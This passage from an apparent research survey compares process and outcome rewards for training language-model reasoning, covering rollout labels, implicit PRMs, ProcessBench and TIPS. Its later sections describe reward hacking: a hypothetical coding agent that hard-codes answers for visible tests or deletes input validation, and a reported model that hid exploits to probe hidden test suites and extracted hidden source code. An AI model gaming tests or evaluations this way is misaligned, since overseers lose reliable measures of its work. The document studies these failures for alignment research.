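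Rewarding each step with its advantage is equivalent to giving an outcome reward plus potential-based shaping. The potential is the completer's value, except that a finished solution has a potential of zero. Each step's total reward then equals its advantage, which is the change in value for every step before the last and the outcome minus the preceding value for the last step.

The theorem holds for any potential, not just the completer's value. Developers could use the number of commas written so far, reset to zero at the end, and the best policy would still be the one that most often reaches the right answer. Similarly, if they kept the outcome reward and added only the changes in a person's rating of the unfinished solution, with the same reset, that person's standards would not affect which policy is optimal. Process supervision can make endorsed reasoning optimal over unendorsed reasoning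 with the same answer only if some of its rewards do not cancel out over the solution.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) applies this kind of argument to automatic process supervision. Let J(π) be the average outcome reward of a policy π. If developers reward π with the advantages of another policy μ, such as the completer, π's average total reward is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximizes this total also maximizes J, whether μ is strong or weak.

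Jia and colleagues also prove, more broadly, that learning from final totals takes about as much data as learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This result assumes that the data cover the steps a policy might take. They conclude that any performance gap between the two methods probably comes from the algorithms.

That result doesn't make human step labels redundant. In their model, the outcome is by definition the sum of the true step rewards, so the step rewards can't be used to mark down a solution with a perfect outcome. An annotator can do this by rejecting the step "2 days in a day" in a solution that ends with the correct answer, 12.

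### Paying for the values themselves

Developers don't always reward the change in score from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues trained a PRM to predict hard labels, and they reward the policy with its raw score at the end of each step. If a training algorithm adds up raw scores like these, the intermediate values don't cancel as they would if it added up changes.

Suppose the policy's first step brings the completer's chance of success to 0.9. The policy then writes five more steps that leave that chance unchanged and finishes with a wrong answer. Its total is six times 0.9, or 5.4. A correct solution in two steps, with values of 0.9 and 1.0, totals 1.9. The table compares both with the earlier example, for a problem that the completer solves half the time when it starts from the beginning.

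| Values after each step | Final answer | Sum of advantages | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0 | Right | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 1.0 | Right | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 six times, then 0 | Wrong | −0.5 | 5.4 |

The wrong solution has the highest sum of values, and the solution with a detour has a higher sum than the direct one. Rewarding this sum favors longer solutions, regardless of whether the answer is correct or the steps are sound.

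*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in training. Policies rewarded with values from strong completers learned only to rephrase the question instead of solving it. A strong completer can solve the problem after any number of rephrasings, so each rephrasing gets a high value even though it makes no progress.

Rewarding raw values can also fail when all solutions have the same length. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step task. The agent first picks route B or route C, which earns no reward in either case, and then makes a second choice. On route B, the better choice earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. On route C, they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to take B and earn 1.

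Suppose the values come from a completer that always makes the worse second choice. Choosing B then has a value of 0, and choosing C has a value of 1/2. An agent that makes the better second choice collects 0 + 1 = 1 on route B and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 on route C. It therefore learns to take C and loses a third of the achievable reward. The sum counts part of C's payoff twice, once when the agent picks the route and again when it collects the payoff.

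With advantages, the agent gets 0 + 1 on route B and 1/2 + 1/6 on route C. These sums equal the true payoffs of 1 and 2/3, so the agent takes B even though the completer would have done badly there.

Both failures are possible with raw values, but not inevitable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training Mistral-7B with step scores raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, while training with an ORM raised it to 81.8 percent. The researchers also penalized the policy for moving far from its starting point, which may have limited any padding. But these figures measure only final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the steps became sounder.

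### The future inside the label

Developers can optimize one step at a time, as Uesato and colleagues did when they kept the highest-scoring candidate for each step. With human approval, this removes a reason to tamper, because the supervisor scores each action before its effects can change the score. It may not restore outcome independence when the labels come from rollouts.

With rollout labels, the winning candidate is the one from which the completer most often reaches the right answer. Developers no longer add later rewards to the step's reward, but the labeling program produces the label by running the solution to its end several times. The step's reward therefore still depends on results, through the label instead of the training algorithm.

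Rollout labels pass the test for outcome independence only in a literal sense. The second step of the Tyrion solution keeps its label even if the policy goes on to answer 13, because the label depends on the completer's continuations, not the policy's. But outcome independence is meant to prevent a policy from increasing its reward by gaming the result.

In the earlier example, managers rate an AI adviser's recommendations by profits. Suppose developers instead simulate the following year eight times after each recommendation and score it by how often profits reach a target. A recommendation that makes the accounts easier to manipulate still scores higher if the simulated adviser manipulates them, and the adviser benefits immediately instead of a year later.

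Training a PRM on such labels doesn't remove the problem. The PRM scores a recommendation before anything has happened, but its score is a prediction of the measured result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* draws a related distinction between two kinds of reward, based on where the evaluation criterion comes from and how reusable it is, not on when the score is produced.

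A human supervisor may also consider where an action will lead, but they can reject a plan that would probably succeed if they object to its methods. That objection can't be read from a success rate, and it matters most in tasks where misconduct raises the measured rate of success.

### Advantages as an aid to exploration

Setlur and colleagues write that their process rewards should "indirectly maximize" the correctness of the final answer. They contrast this with the conventional view that process rewards should measure whether steps are correct or relevant. In their view, a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. That is a reasonable way to design a training aid, but it gives up endorsement as a goal.

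They prefer advantages to values because an advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of success, while a value also reflects how promising the solution was before that step. In one of their examples, a search program must decide which unfinished solutions to keep. One candidate step comes from a promising solution but lowers its chance of success by 0.05. Another comes from a less promising solution and raises its chance by 0.20. A program that ranks by value keeps the harmful step, while one that also considers advantages can keep the helpful one. In reinforcement learning, advantages can reward a useful step even when the solution ends in a wrong answer, which encourages the policy to explore more approaches.

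The choice of completer, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, determines how much the advantages help. If the prover is the policy itself, the advantages change only the size of the update, because a standard algorithm already compares each step's chance of success with the average at that point. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one after almost none, so both give advantages close to zero.

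The most useful provers lie in between. One way to build them is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if any succeeds. If the policy succeeds on one attempt with probability p, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose it succeeds 20 percent of the time after one step and 5 percent after another. With four attempts, the rates are 59 and 19 percent, and the gap between the steps grows from 15 to about 40 points. With 32 attempts, the rates are 99.9 and 81 percent, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. In the paper's search experiments, four attempts worked best for most policies.

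This makes a step's reward depend on which model is most useful for training. Replacing the prover changes the reward even when the step and the problem stay the same. Setlur and colleagues found that a weak prover can improve a stronger policy. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter policies.

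On MATH, policies trained with the added advantages were over 7 percent more accurate than policies trained on outcomes alone, and about six times as sample-efficient. Setlur and colleagues note that earlier automatic PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2 percent. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, so they show that rollout labels can make outcome training faster and more effective, but not that the labels make the reasoning sounder.

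The method also differs from pure reward shaping. Its objective combines the outcome reward with the prover's advantage for each step, but it doesn't penalize a step for leading to negative prover advantages later. The added rewards therefore don't cancel, and they can pull the policy toward steps that suit the prover better than the policy. Setlur and colleagues so look for provers whose ranking of steps doesn't conflict too much with the policy's. A mismatch would change whose success the reward measures, but it wouldn't add a judgment of the step itself.

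### Step rewards without step labels

If rollout labels mainly redistribute information about outcomes, it should be possible to get similar rewards without running rollouts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, do this with what they call an implicit PRM. They train an ORM on final-answer labels but build it so that its score for a solution splits into scores for each step.

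The ORM is itself a language model. Its score for a solution y is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability the model assigns to the text of the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability according to a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of solutions with right answers relative to those with wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per step. That term is the step's reward. The rewards add up to the outcome score because of how the researchers defined it.

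Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after any step is a kind of average of the outcome scores of all continuations the reference model could write:

running total = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)].

Here E is the average over those continuations. When β is very large, the formula approaches the ordinary average, which corresponds to a soft rollout label. When β is close to zero, it approaches the highest score among the continuations, which corresponds to a hard label. Implicit rewards and rollout labels are therefore different summaries of where the continuations end. They also use different scores, since implicit rewards average those of a learned ORM, while rollout labels use checked answers.

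Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 math problems, trained reward models on them, and used the models for best-of-N selection on MATH. Collecting step labels in the manner of *Math-Shepherd* took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM, yet the implicit PRM chose correct solutions more often. Adding the step labels to its training brought no further improvement, as one would expect if the labels contained little information beyond the outcomes. But the experiment measured only whether the chosen answers were correct, so it could have missed an improvement in recognizing unsound steps that lead to correct answers.

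*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) applies this approach to reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. The policy writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the system uses the results to update the implicit PRM during training. PRIME then combines the implicit step rewards with the outcome reward to update the policy (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The policy gets feedback on every token without a person, judge model or rollout evaluating any step.

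Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1 percent over the starting model on several reasoning benchmarks. This figure includes the effect of the outcome reward, so it doesn't show how much the step rewards contributed.

PRIME illustrates why a reward's form is a poor guide to its source. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) contrasts implicit PRMs, which use weaker signals such as outcomes, with PRMs trained on annotated steps. But if the annotations are rollout labels, they also come from outcomes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) contrasts PRIME with its own method, which takes token rewards from a PRM trained to judge whether steps are correct. That method applies a different standard only if the PRM's labels came from something other than the final answer.

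### Limits of the equivalence

The cancellation is exact when the rewards are exact advantages, but developers only have estimates. Some errors in those estimates are harmless. If one PRM scores every unfinished solution and developers reward each step by the change in score, an error in an intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The total reward then depends only on the first and last scores, and developers can replace the last score with a check of the answer.

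If a model predicts each advantage separately, its errors needn't cancel. Suppose it overestimates the advantage of a stock phrase by 0.1 every time. A policy could then increase its total reward by repeating the phrase, whatever answer it reaches. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies errors and lets the policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores, and it describes a method called PURE that responds to this problem. Jia and colleagues give a bound on the possible loss, which grows with the prediction error, the number of steps and how poorly the training data cover the steps the policy comes to take.

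Implicit rewards have a similar weakness. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that implicit rewards fit their training data as well as explicit PRMs do but often generalize poorly. Such errors can make a reward track the outcome less closely without bringing it closer to what people would endorse.

The sum must also give every step reward the same weight. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, step rewards of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.7 sum to 0.43. A solution that stays at 0.5 for two steps and rises to 1 on the third gets 0.41, although it also ends with the right answer. Ng and colleagues' method handles this by setting each step reward to γ times the new potential, minus the old one. The discounted rewards then sum to γⁿVₙ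 − V₀, which depends on the outcome and the number of steps but not on the values in between.

The equivalence also doesn't cover every use of a PRM. In best-of-N, developers often give a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. The solution with values 0.9, 0.3 and 1 then gets 0.3, while the one with 0.9 and 1 gets 0.9. An early mistake therefore lowers a solution's score even if the policy later repairs it, much as it would with human labels. However, a sound step also lowers the score if the completer often fails to reach the right answer from it, and the Tyrion solution avoids a penalty because its value never drops.

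Finally, the theorems concern the optimal policy, not how training reaches it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. In this sense, shaping gives the learner a head start, which can matter a great deal if training stops before the policy is optimal.

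Rollout labels can also matter when many policies earn the same total reward. Two policies that always reach the right answer earn the same total, even if only one of them reasons soundly, and the theorems don't predict which one training will find. If sound steps raise the completer's chance of success more dependably than unsound ones, rollout labels could lead the policy toward sound reasoning in practice, although an error that happened to have the same value would earn just as much. How often they lead to sound reasoning depends partly on whether reward models trained on them learn to recognize unsound steps.

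## Do reward models trained on rollout labels learn to check the reasoning?

A reward model trained on rollout labels must predict them from the problem and the steps so far, without running the completer or seeing the correct answer. The easiest way to predict success may be to check whether the steps make sense. If so, the model could learn to recognize sound reasoning even though nobody labeled it. This is the best reply to the argument that rollout labels are outcome rewards in another form, because that argument is about exact values, which a trained model only approximates. DeepMind's ORM makes the reply plausible, since its predictions agreed with human step labels more often than with its own training labels.

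Whether reward models learn to check the reasoning depends on how often wrong steps lead to wrong answers. If they nearly always do, a model that checks steps will predict the labels well, and training will reinforce the checking. But if wrong steps often lead to right answers, training penalizes the model for giving those steps low scores. For example, the rollout label for "there are 2 days in a day" is good, so a model that gives that step a low score has made a prediction error.

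### Early evidence from easy problems

On grade-school problems, rollout labels seem to match human labels closely. The hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* agreed with the researchers' own up to 86 percent of the time, while labels from older automatic methods, which compare each step with those of a reference solution, agreed at most 76 percent of the time.

An overall figure like this can hide poor performance on wrong steps. If 80 percent of the steps were sound, a program that called every step good would match 80 percent of the labels.

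An example in the paper illustrates the problem with a question from a Hungarian national exam, about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The ORM's preferred solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d, where d is the difference between neighboring terms, and ends with a wrong answer. The PRM scored that step only 0.53. The PRM's preferred solution has the right answer, and the researchers present it as correct. But it gives the same sum as 108 + 30d, when it should be 108 + 15d, before still arriving at the correct value of d = −3. The PRM scored this incorrect step 0.85, higher than the incorrect step in the solution with the wrong answer.

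### A test of finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a more systematic test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-source models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested must identify the first wrong step in each solution or conclude that there is none. The test covers only the first error because later steps may follow validly from a wrong number, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such steps are correct.

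Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics decided where the first error was. They looked for invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as well as miscalculations. At least three annotators had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because no three out of five annotators agreed. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions, which means the test measures agreement with experts who knew the answer.

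The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model correctly locates the error and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. It is low if either accuracy is low. A model that accepts 95 percent of sound solutions but locates the error in only 4 percent of flawed ones scores 7.7 out of 100.

The annotations also show that a right answer is much weaker evidence of sound steps on harder problems. Among solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from models of 2024 or earlier, but Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in newer ones. The reasoning was unsound in 46 percent of the right answers to preliminary problems from the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and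 42 percent of those to high-school olympiad problems from an online community.

### Human, judge and rollout labels compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also from the Qwen team, compares PRMs trained on different labels. The team generated 860,000 solutions, labeled them once with eight rollouts per step and once with a larger Qwen model as judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They trained two more PRMs on existing data, one on the rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* and one on OpenAI's human labels. The table shows each PRM's F1 on ProcessBench and its average accuracy when choosing among eight solutions on seven other benchmarks.

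| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 (four sets) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollout (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on the team's rollout labels was the best of the four on grade-school problems, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Its score fell by almost three quarters on Omni-MATH. The score of the PRM trained on human labels fell less, although its training data included only MATH problems and less than a third as many solutions.

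Rollout labels produced two kinds of failure on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels was too lenient, accepting 95 percent of the sound solutions but locating only 4 percent of the errors. The one trained on the team's own rollout labels located 12 percent of the errors but rejected 46 percent of the sound solutions. Such rejections would be expected if the completer often fails on hard problems, because a sound step gets a bad label whenever no continuation succeeds. A PRM trained on the same solutions as the team's rollout PRM, but with judge labels, rejected only 5 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

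Human labels were still far from sufficient, since the PRM trained on them located 30 percent of the errors on Omni-MATH. The comparison may also make human labels look slightly better than they are, because OpenAI's labelers and the ProcessBench annotators had much the same task of finding the first mistake with the answer available.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer experiments. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo labels got a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the PRM that scored best had additional large-scale step supervision.

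### Why the order reverses on best-of-8

On best-of-8, the human-labeled PRM scored one percentage point lower than the PRM trained on the team's rollout labels. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the gap is so small and majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2 percent. But Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that they could test separately.

Best-of-N evaluates a PRM only by whether the solution it selects has the right final answer. Suppose one of eight solutions reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and the other seven end in wrong answers. A PRM that correctly gives the invalid step a low score may select one of the other seven, and so do worse on this measure than a PRM that fails to detect the error and selects the first solution.

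To test this, Zhang and colleagues used the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. They compared three PRMs, one trained on the team's rollout labels, one on the judge labels and one on the human labels, and the ranking was the reverse of the best-of-8 ranking. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the wrong step in about 3 of the 259 solutions of this kind from Omni-MATH, compared with about 73 for the human-labeled PRM.

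Developers who choose reward models by final accuracy can therefore favor models that tolerate flawed reasoning. This weakens the negative alignment tax argument, which held that developers would adopt the safer method because it performs better. OpenAI's evidence for that argument also came from best-of-N, where marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step can only lower the score.

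Some PRMs' scores also seem to depend more on the answer than on the steps. Zhang and colleagues checked which step of a solution got each PRM's lowest score, since that score largely determines how the solution ranks. For four publicly available PRMs, including the original one from *Math-Shepherd*, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. ProcessBench solutions average five to nine steps. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step of a solution that long, it would fall on the last one 11 to 20 percent of the time.

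Zhang and colleagues say PRMs tend to score the last step lowest because developers optimize them for best-of-N. For PRMs trained on rollout labels, the labels alone may explain this. A failed solution ends with a value of zero, so a PRM that predicts values well will tend to give its lowest score at the end, even if the mistake came much earlier. This explanation also fits the finding that PRMs trained on rollout labels chose solutions best when the researchers used only the last step's score. With human or judge labels, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better, as one would expect if each score concerned its own step.

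### Keeping only the labels that agree

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them scored about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels. The team used the same kind of filter for its released PRMs. The smaller one had an average F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6 percent, better on both measures than any PRM in the table. A PRM can therefore get better at finding errors and choosing right answers at the same time.

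It is less clear which standard the filtered labels represent. In the problem about Tyrion's masks, rollout labeling would mark "2 days in a day" as correct and a strict judge would reject it, so the filter would discard the solution. The filter would also remove most other cases in which a bad step leads to a good result. The PRM therefore trains on steps where the two standards agree and learns little about how to score steps where they conflict.

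Yet the smaller released PRM located the wrong step in 56 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. It had probably learned from mistakes that lead to wrong answers and recognized similar mistakes that don't. The reply predicts this kind of generalization, but the result can't be attributed to rollout labels alone, because the judge could veto any label and was told to check whether steps were correct.

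### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

TIPS is better evidence for the reply, though it also uses no rollout labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) give a language model a problem and a finished solution. The model writes out its thoughts, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the step marks never affect the reward directly.

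For each solution, the model makes several attempts, and training reinforces everything in the attempts whose reward is above the group's average, including the thoughts and the step marks. If careful checking leads to better predictions, the model should learn to check more carefully. The researchers used only 3,200 labeled solutions to MATH problems. All the methods compared in the table start from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

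| Method | Training labels | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 (four sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | None | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| SCAN | Rollout, with noise reduction | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |

With a version of the model trained to produce longer reasoning, TIPS raised the average from 60.3 to 85.2, the highest of any trained PRM in the comparison. The PRM trained on rollout labels again did well on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems, where prompting the untrained model worked better.

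Outcome labels alone can't explain the success of TIPS, since the implicit PRM had about 60 times as many. The gain seems to come from having the model write out its checks. When Fan and colleagues had it give only the labels, training raised its F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain either, since training the same model to solve math problems left its F1 at 62.8, slightly below where it started.

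The prompt set the standard for a good step by telling the model to mark a step wrong if it is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier incorrect step. The model could follow these instructions fairly well before training. TIPS therefore shows that outcome rewards can make a model better at using a standard it can already apply, but not that they can teach one from scratch.

### What the theorem guarantees

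Fan and colleagues support their method with a result from information theory. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true step labels, Z the text the model writes before its verdict, and R the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. Uncertainty, written H, is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(Z; Y | R) is the information that the text adds about the step labels, beyond what R already contains. They prove that

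I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes. The second depends on P, the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong, and is zero if none are. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know which steps are right. It measures the coupling, and if it is large, the guarantee disappears.

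Suppose half of the solutions have right answers, the model cannot predict which ones before it writes, and 10 percent of its verdicts are wrong. The first term is then 1 bit and the second is 0.47 bits. The third can be calculated from the ProcessBench counts, using the simplest possible label, which records only whether a solution contains a wrong step. On GSM8K the third term is 0.11 bits, so the text must contain at least 0.42 bits about the steps. On Omni-MATH it is 0.70 bits, which makes the right side negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that the text contains any information about the steps.

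Even with perfect coupling, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model finds the error. D is a yes-or-no question, so the right side of the inequality can't exceed 1 bit, while identifying the first wrong step among eight can take 3 bits. A model could satisfy the inequality by solving the problem itself, comparing answers and writing that the solution is wrong, since a wrong answer implies a wrong step. The evidence that TIPS locates errors comes from the experiments.

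The method failed in one of those experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, kept getting better at predicting outcomes during training, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut for spotting wrong solutions without properly checking the steps. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. An outcome reward is the same for a shortcut as for real checking if both give the right verdict, so the result depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

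Gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools over several turns, TIPS raised the rate at which the longer-thinking model correctly identified the first error from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a looser link between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail by omitting an action or gathering too little evidence, without taking any clearly wrong step.

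### The limits of outcome data in long solutions

Coupling also weakens with distance. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares a long chain of reasoning to a production line that has an inspection only at the end. Suppose a step is either sound or flawed, and an observer tries to tell which from final results alone. In Emadi's model, every later step reduces the statistical difference between the two cases by at least a factor η, a number below 1. With k steps remaining, the observer needs on the order of

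1 / (ηᵏ Δ²)

results, where Δ² measures how different the two cases are immediately after the step. The number grows exponentially with k. If η is 0.9 and Δ² is 0.1, a million results are too few to judge a step more than about 110 steps from the end. If η is 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps.

The value of η depends on how later steps affect a mistake. If a wrong number always carries through to the answer, the difference in results between sound and flawed beginnings never shrinks, and the theorem doesn't apply. If later steps often repair mistakes or introduce new ones, the results soon become similar. The assumption that every step shrinks the difference is therefore strong, but it seems more reasonable for long solutions to hard problems than for short solutions to easy ones.

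Rollouts face the same limit, because they too reach a result only after all the remaining steps. Emadi argues that extra rollouts soon stop helping, because rollouts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. In an experiment on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, so no number of rollouts is worth more than about two independent ones. This is a smaller problem for rollout labels, because continuations from the same step largely share that step's value, which the label is meant to estimate. The bigger problem is that sound and flawed steps early in a long solution may have nearly the same value.

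Emadi also argues that as chains get longer, it becomes exponentially harder to meet the data requirement behind Jia and colleagues' comparison of outcomes and step rewards.

None of this contradicts the results for TIPS, because Emadi's theorem concerns what a learner can infer about valid steps from outcomes alone. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, which gives it much information about what a valid step looks like. Outcomes may be enough to train the model to use that information, even if they contain too little to teach it a standard for early steps from scratch.

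### Finding errors and endorsing steps

In mathematics, experts mostly agree on what counts as a mistake and wouldn't endorse a step that contains one, so testing whether a reward model finds errors is a reasonable way to test whether it recognizes steps that experts would endorse. High scores on ProcessBench therefore count against the view that a reward model needs human-labeled training data to recognize sound reasoning.

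The scores may understate some models' ability to detect errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake can look plausible until its consequences appear in a later step. If a model flags only the later step, ProcessBench counts that as a failure. Flagging the later step may be enough for best-of-N, where one low score can rule out the whole solution, but in reinforcement learning the penalty would fall on the wrong step.

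But the models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions had not trained against the PRMs being tested, so the scores don't show how well a PRM would work with a policy that learns to exploit its mistakes. Such a policy would have many mistakes to exploit. Two annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed 60 judgments by the TIPS model with an F1 of 77.7 and found that it had located the first error in 47 cases but explained the error correctly in only 38 of those.

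Endorsing a step also requires more than finding no errors in it. OpenAI's labelers had to consider whether a step was appropriate and easy to verify, while ProcessBench tests only whether a model can locate the first error. A business adviser's plan to mislead an auditor might contain no false statement or faulty deduction, so a reward model that is excellent at finding errors could give every step a high score.

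Finally, outcome training doesn't show whether the standard in the prompt is the right one. Fan and colleagues told their model to reject unsupported steps, but other developers could tell it to accept any step that leads toward the answer. If both versions predicted final answers equally well, they would receive the same reward. Only a comparison with people's judgments would show which version rewards the steps people endorse.

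## What happens when a bad step helps to get a good result?

In mathematics, wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer, and even "2 days in a day" probably gets only about the same rollout label as a sound step. In other kinds of work, a step that people would reject can raise the chance of a good result, and it then gets a higher rollout label than the steps people would endorse.

Uesato and colleagues expected this divergence outside math. They generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise.

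### A repair that passes the tests

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of label can disagree. A coding agent has to repair a function that miscounts the days between two dates in leap years. The agent can read the project's five tests, and a program counts the repair as successful if it passes all of them. The agent could start to rewrite the calculation. This general repair is hard to get right, and a completer that continues from it passes the tests 60 percent of the time. Or the agent could add a few lines that recognize the dates in the five tests and return the expected numbers. A completer that continues from there passes 95 percent of the time.

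The soft rollout labels are 0.60 for the general repair and 0.95 for special-casing the tests. If the chance of success was 0.50 before the step, the advantages are 0.10 and 0.45. A reviewer who reads the code rejects the special-casing, because the function still gets other leap years wrong.

More rollouts make the problem worse, because special-casing gets the higher soft label about 94 percent of the time with eight rollouts per step and nearly always with 32. The difference doesn't show up in hard labels, since at least one of eight rollouts passes more than 99.9 percent of the time from either step, and both count as good. The coupling between steps and outcomes that TIPS relies on may be as tight here as in math, but here the objectionable step predicts success.

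Suppose the developers improve the tests by adding hidden ones with other dates. Special-casing now fails unless the completer later removes it and starts again. But the agent could also make the rest of the function easier to repair by deleting the code that rejects impossible dates, such as February 30. The table gives invented success rates for all three steps.

| What the program checks | General repair | Special-casing the tests | Deleting the date check |
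|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 60% | 95% | 75% |
| Visible tests and hidden tests with other dates | 55% | 3% | 70% |
| All of these and a test with impossible dates | 50% | 2% | 5% |

The general repair gets the highest label only in the last row, and even there the program checks only the finished code. An agent that found the file of hidden tests and copied the answers would pass. The labels will match the reviewer's judgments only when the outcome measure covers everything people care about, including how the agent got its result.

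Developers can keep adding checks, but like penalties for detected tampering, these cover only the problems that somebody notices.

### Cheating in agent evaluations

Real evaluations of coding agents now show a gap of this kind. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

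METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs.

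| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and a gap that large can arise even if the model cheated in only a minority of its runs. A few long tasks can change the estimate greatly, and METR had no data for several of them after it discarded the runs with cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

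The figures are for finished tasks, not step labels. But rollout labels depend on a program that checks whether a continuation succeeded. If that program accepts whatever passes, it applies the standard in the bottom row, and a step that sets up a successful exploit gets a high label.

### Rewarding steps by foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that Google DeepMind researchers designed around outcome independence. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy involving at least two steps that work only in combination.

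In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

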